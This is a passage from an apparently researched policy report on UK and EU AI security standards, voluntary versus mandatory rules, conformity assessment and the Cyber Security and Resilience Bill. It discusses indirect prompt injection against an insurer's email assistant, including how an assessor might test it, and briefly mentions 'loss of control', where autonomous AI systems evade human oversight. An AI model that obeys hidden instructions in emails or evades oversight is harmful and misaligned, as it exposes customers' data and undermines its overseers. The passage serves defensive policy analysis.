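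The wait matters less than it would have a year ago, because the EU has postponed the duties that the standard supports. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a new deadline of 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, and according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028. Separately, in a notice of 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

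| | EN 304 223 | Draft EN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | ETSI, from the UK Code | CEN and CENELEC, for the AI Act |
| Main target | AI systems in general | High-risk AI systems |
| Ordinary IT security | Included | Left to other standards |
| Arranged by | Stage of the system's life | Mainly type of attack |
| Indirect prompt injection | Not named in the provisions | Defined |
| Testing | Independent testers recommended | Includes a clause on red-team testing |

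CEN and CENELEC agreed with DSIT that AI needs security rules of its own, but their draft is much narrower, covering only what is specific to AI. For attacks such as data poisoning, it sets out separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Its clause on threats to generative AI is about a page long, compared with roughly three pages for data poisoning. The draft has no normative references, which are other documents needed to apply it, so firms will be able to follow it without following EN 304 223.

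British firms will probably end up with both EN 304 223 and EN 18282. As a member of CEN and CENELEC, the UK will have to adopt the finished EN 18282, and BSI has already published a British edition of the draft, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026). The insurer's email assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, so EN 304 223 suits it better. A tool for pricing life insurance is high-risk, and a company selling one in the EU will need EN 18282 or some other evidence of compliance, even if it has followed EN 304 223 carefully.

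## Whether voluntary requirements change practice

EN 304 223 has no legal force, so it improves security only if firms follow it, by choice or because their customers insist. DSIT expected enough firms to follow it. Some respondents to its consultation wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once, and others thought the text too general or too costly to follow.

### The case for a voluntary code

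A voluntary text can reach more countries than a British law, since a foreign government can adopt an ETSI standard without copying an act of the UK Parliament. This matters because many of the models that British firms use come from abroad. A voluntary text is also quicker to produce. The Code became a European Standard within eleven months, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the UK's main law on the security of essential services, has taken more than five years to develop, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

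DSIT also argued that AI suppliers could use the Code to stand out from their competitors. If two companies offer an insurer the same email assistant at the same price, and only one can document how it tested the model, the insurer has a reason to choose that one. But this works only if buyers ask about security. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 15% of businesses reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Among large businesses the figure was 48%, so a supplier might win business from banks this way, but probably not from corner shops.

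New regulation also burdens small firms. A bank can give it to its compliance department, but a company of five people has to take someone off product work to comply.

In its response to the consultation, the government repeated a promise to legislate for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, so DSIT was not against binding rules in general. The Code covered those companies and other organisations too.

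### The case for compulsion

When an insurer's AI assistant leaks a customer's record, much of the harm falls on the customer, but the insurer decides how much to spend on prevention. Data protection law only partly corrects this mismatch, and only for personal data.

DSIT told respondents worried about cost that it believed the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. This leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the security reduces that likelihood. Suppose an insurer can buy a £20,000 testing programme that cuts the chance of a leak in a given year from 10% to 5%, and a leak would cost the insurer £100,000. The programme would save the insurer £5,000 on average, which is less than its price. If a leak would also cause customers £500,000 of harm, the programme would prevent £30,000 of damage on average and be worth having, but the insurer would still have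 no financial reason to buy it.

Those numbers are invented, but real ones support a similar conclusion. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, DSIT found that the most disruptive one had a median cost of £0 and a 95th-percentile cost of £4,000. Firms estimated these costs themselves, most of the attacks were phishing, and surveys of this size capture rare disasters badly. Still, a small firm that looked only at its own likely losses could reasonably decide to do very little.

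Deciding which provisions to make mandatory is difficult. A regulator could easily check whether a firm has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (provision 6.4), but it would struggle to enforce provision 2.2, on withstanding attacks. Making the whole Code law would punish some firms for failing to do the impossible. DSIT described the minority as wanting to mandate "elements" of the requirements, which is more workable.

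### What the consultation can settle

Four of DSIT's questions bear on this dispute. The rows do not all add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the draft have enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Would it have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Do you agree with DSIT's analysis of the alternatives? | 98 | 64% | 20% | 15% |
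| Should government take other measures as well? | 101 | 48% | 27% | 26% |

DSIT treated the 45% of respondents who were satisfied with the level of detail as majority support, and gave this as one reason for not adding sub-provisions. The written comments seem to weaken that reason. About 48 people were satisfied, and DSIT reports further comments from 48 of them, so nearly all of them commented. Their most common request was for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance, and this was also the most common request from people who said no.

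Some of the 48 presumably meant that the text was fine if it came with a guide, and DSIT did commission one. But the guide is optional and cannot settle what counts as compliance. For example, the Code asks firms to review their training material "regularly", and one assessor might accept a review every two years while another might not. A customer can avoid this ambiguity by specifying an interval in the contract. However, respondents also complained that the draft was too prescriptive about testing, so adding more detail throughout would have lost DSIT some support.

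The 62% figure shows that firms expected the Code to cost them something, but it is weak evidence on whether they could afford it. DSIT asked organisations about "any financial implications, as well as other impacts", so a firm that expected to spend one afternoon on the Code could truthfully say yes. DSIT also asked for data, but very few of the 35 organisations that elaborated gave any. They wrote more about staff time and capability, and a few doubted that they could find people with the right skills. DSIT's reply contained no cost estimate either.

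The 64% who agreed with DSIT about the alternatives were judging a whole list of them, so the figure doesn't measure views on regulation alone. DSIT's figures for those who disagreed are inconsistent, since 20% of 98 is about 20 people but it reports comments from 28 who "answered 'no'". One theme in those comments was agreement that regulation would be burdensome, so DSIT probably included some people who had not said no. DSIT described support for mandatory requirements as "frequently cited", its label for themes raised by at least 15% of respondents to a question. If that means 15% of the 28, as few as five people may have expressed that support.

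Respondents who wanted other measures most often mentioned investment in skills. Smaller numbers suggested a certification scheme or using government procurement to promote the Code. Either would put pressure on suppliers without a new law. DSIT said it was talking to certification firms and working with procurement colleagues, but promised neither measure. It had also commissioned a study of the UK market, which found a significant number of AI security services that matched parts of the Code, so firms that want help can probably buy it.

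### The precedent of consumer devices

The UK had already published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors and smart speakers, in October 2018. Like the AI code, it had thirteen points, and part of it eventually became law.

| Step | Consumer devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
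| European Standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Specification for assessment | TS 103 701, August 2021 | TS 104 216 |
| Duties in force under UK law | April 2024 | None based on the Code |

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations bar manufacturers from shipping devices with a universal default password such as "admin". Manufacturers must also publish a way to report security flaws and tell buyers how long the device will receive security updates. They can comply by meeting the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The rest of the thirteen points in the 2018 code of practice for consumer IoT security did not become legal duties under the Act.

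Supporters of mandatory rules can fairly cite this history as evidence. The government began consulting on such rules in May 2019, only seven months after it published the voluntary code. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one in ten device makers had a public policy for reporting vulnerabilities in 2018, and just over one in four in 2022. The voluntary code may have caused some of this progress, though makers could also see that a law was coming. Most makers still had no such policy in 2022, even though it requires little more than a web page and someone to read the emails.

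DSIT can reply that the voluntary stage made the law possible. By the time Parliament acted, industry had an agreed text and a way to test against it, and lawmakers could choose the parts that were cheap and easy to check. Singapore and Finland also used the standard for security labels on consumer devices.

The AI Code could follow the same path as the rules for consumer devices, with Parliament making a few of its simpler provisions law. Good candidates are the policy for reporting vulnerabilities (6.4), the explanation to End-users of how a system uses their data (10.1), and the hashes that let recipients check a model for tampering (8.1.2). If this took as long as it did for consumer devices, the duties would come into force around mid-2030.

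Other features of the precedent do not apply to AI. A baby monitor comes from a manufacturer, and a regulator can tell shops to stop selling it. The insurer assembled its assistant from a downloaded model and its own records and never sold it, so a product law would not cover it. The assistant may also change whenever someone edits its standing instructions. Most importantly, AI has no equivalent of the default password, a common and serious weakness that manufacturers already knew how to remove. The duties that are easiest to enforce would do little against indirect prompt injection. Tight permissions (2.6) would do much more, but a regulator would have to judge what access each system needs.

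### Checking whether a firm conforms

EN 304 223 cites TS 104 216 for evaluating an AI system. TS 104 216 is a technical specification, not a European Standard, and it is not a certification scheme. A certification scheme needs an organisation to approve assessors, decide what counts as a pass and withdraw certificates from firms that stop meeting the requirements.

TS 103 701, the specification for consumer devices, shows how such an assessment can work. The manufacturer lists the provisions it claims to meet and describes how it meets them. A laboratory first checks on paper whether the described design would satisfy each provision, then tests whether the device behaves as described.

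This approach would suit much of EN 304 223. An assessor could compare an inventory of assets (5.1) with what is running on the network, or perform a few actions and look for them in the logs (12.1).

It would work much less well for resistance to attack. Suppose an assessor sends the insurer's assistant 100 emails with hidden instructions and it follows none of them. The assessor can be 95% confident only that such emails succeed less than about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. The assessor also can't test attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The result may no longer hold once the insurer switches to a newer model.

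An assessor can still check whether the firm tested its system, fixed the problems it found and limited what the assistant can access. A certificate based on these checks would be useful as long as buyers understood that it describes the firm's precautions and does not guarantee that attacks will fail. Without a certificate, a firm can declare that it conforms, and a customer who doubts this can pay for an outside assessment.

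### Signs of uptake

The best recent figures on AI security in British firms come from DSIT's breaches survey, which Ipsos ran between August and December 2025. DSIT reports that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Among charities, 25% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 27% of those had such practices or processes.

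That 24% cannot be reliably compared with the 2024 survey, in which 47% had no AI-specific practices and up to 53% therefore had some. The base of the 47% is uncertain, and IFF covered only certain sectors, whereas Ipsos drew a representative sample of UK organisations, most of which are very small. The questions also differed. IFF asked about security practices specific to AI, and Ipsos about managing the risks of using it. A firm that told staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot could say yes to Ipsos without having done anything to protect an AI system from attack. The two surveys therefore cannot show whether practice improved or got worse after DSIT published the Code, let alone whether the Code had any effect.

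The survey's summary gives awareness figures for two related codes but not for the Code itself. When interviewers named the documents, 22% of businesses recognised the Software Security Code of Practice and 16% recognised the Cyber Governance Code of Practice.

These figures probably overstate how many people know the documents, because some people will say they recognise any plausible title. More businesses claimed to recognise the software code, which the government finalised only in 2025, than Cyber Essentials (17%), a government-backed certification scheme launched in 2014.

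Low awareness would matter less if the Code reached firms through their advisers. Only 1% of businesses named the NCSC as a source of security information, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. A small firm might follow several provisions because its IT provider does, without having heard of the Code.

Cyber Essentials also gives a rough idea of what a voluntary scheme can achieve. After more than a decade, 5% of businesses hold the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier, although 24% report having controls in all five areas it covers. Among large businesses, the share holding the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, so some businesses have a commercial reason to get it. If the AI standard does as well as Cyber Essentials, it will probably spread first among large firms and their suppliers.

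National standards bodies were obliged to adopt EN 304 223, so their adoption of it is weak evidence that organisations use it. Contracts that cite the standard, or assessments that suppliers publish, would be much better evidence.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

UK law already imposes a general security duty on some organisations. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover operators of essential services in transport, energy, water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, these organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" against risks to their systems. If a water company uses AI to control its pumps, this duty plausibly covers the AI.

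The Bill would amend those regulations. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a duty to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and to report more fully within 72 hours. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would also have to tell customers likely to have been harmed. The law would require these firms to notify customers, while provision 10.3 of the Code only recommends supporting people affected by an incident.

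On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office said these threats included "loss of control", in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight, and that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses. Loss of control is largely outside the Code's scope.

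The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment far more broadly, as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The two accounts may be compatible, because a broadly worded power can have a modest purpose. Much will depend on the secondary legislation.

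Martin reports that on 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee warned that the Bill falls short of introducing the security standards the country needs, and urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation. The Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

None of these measures, as described, would make the Code's provisions binding. The Code could still gain some legal weight indirectly, because a regulator deciding whether the water company's measures are "appropriate and proportionate" needs something to compare them with, and EN 304 223 is free and already written. The insurer is not in any sector the regulations list, so the Code would remain voluntary for its email assistant even then.
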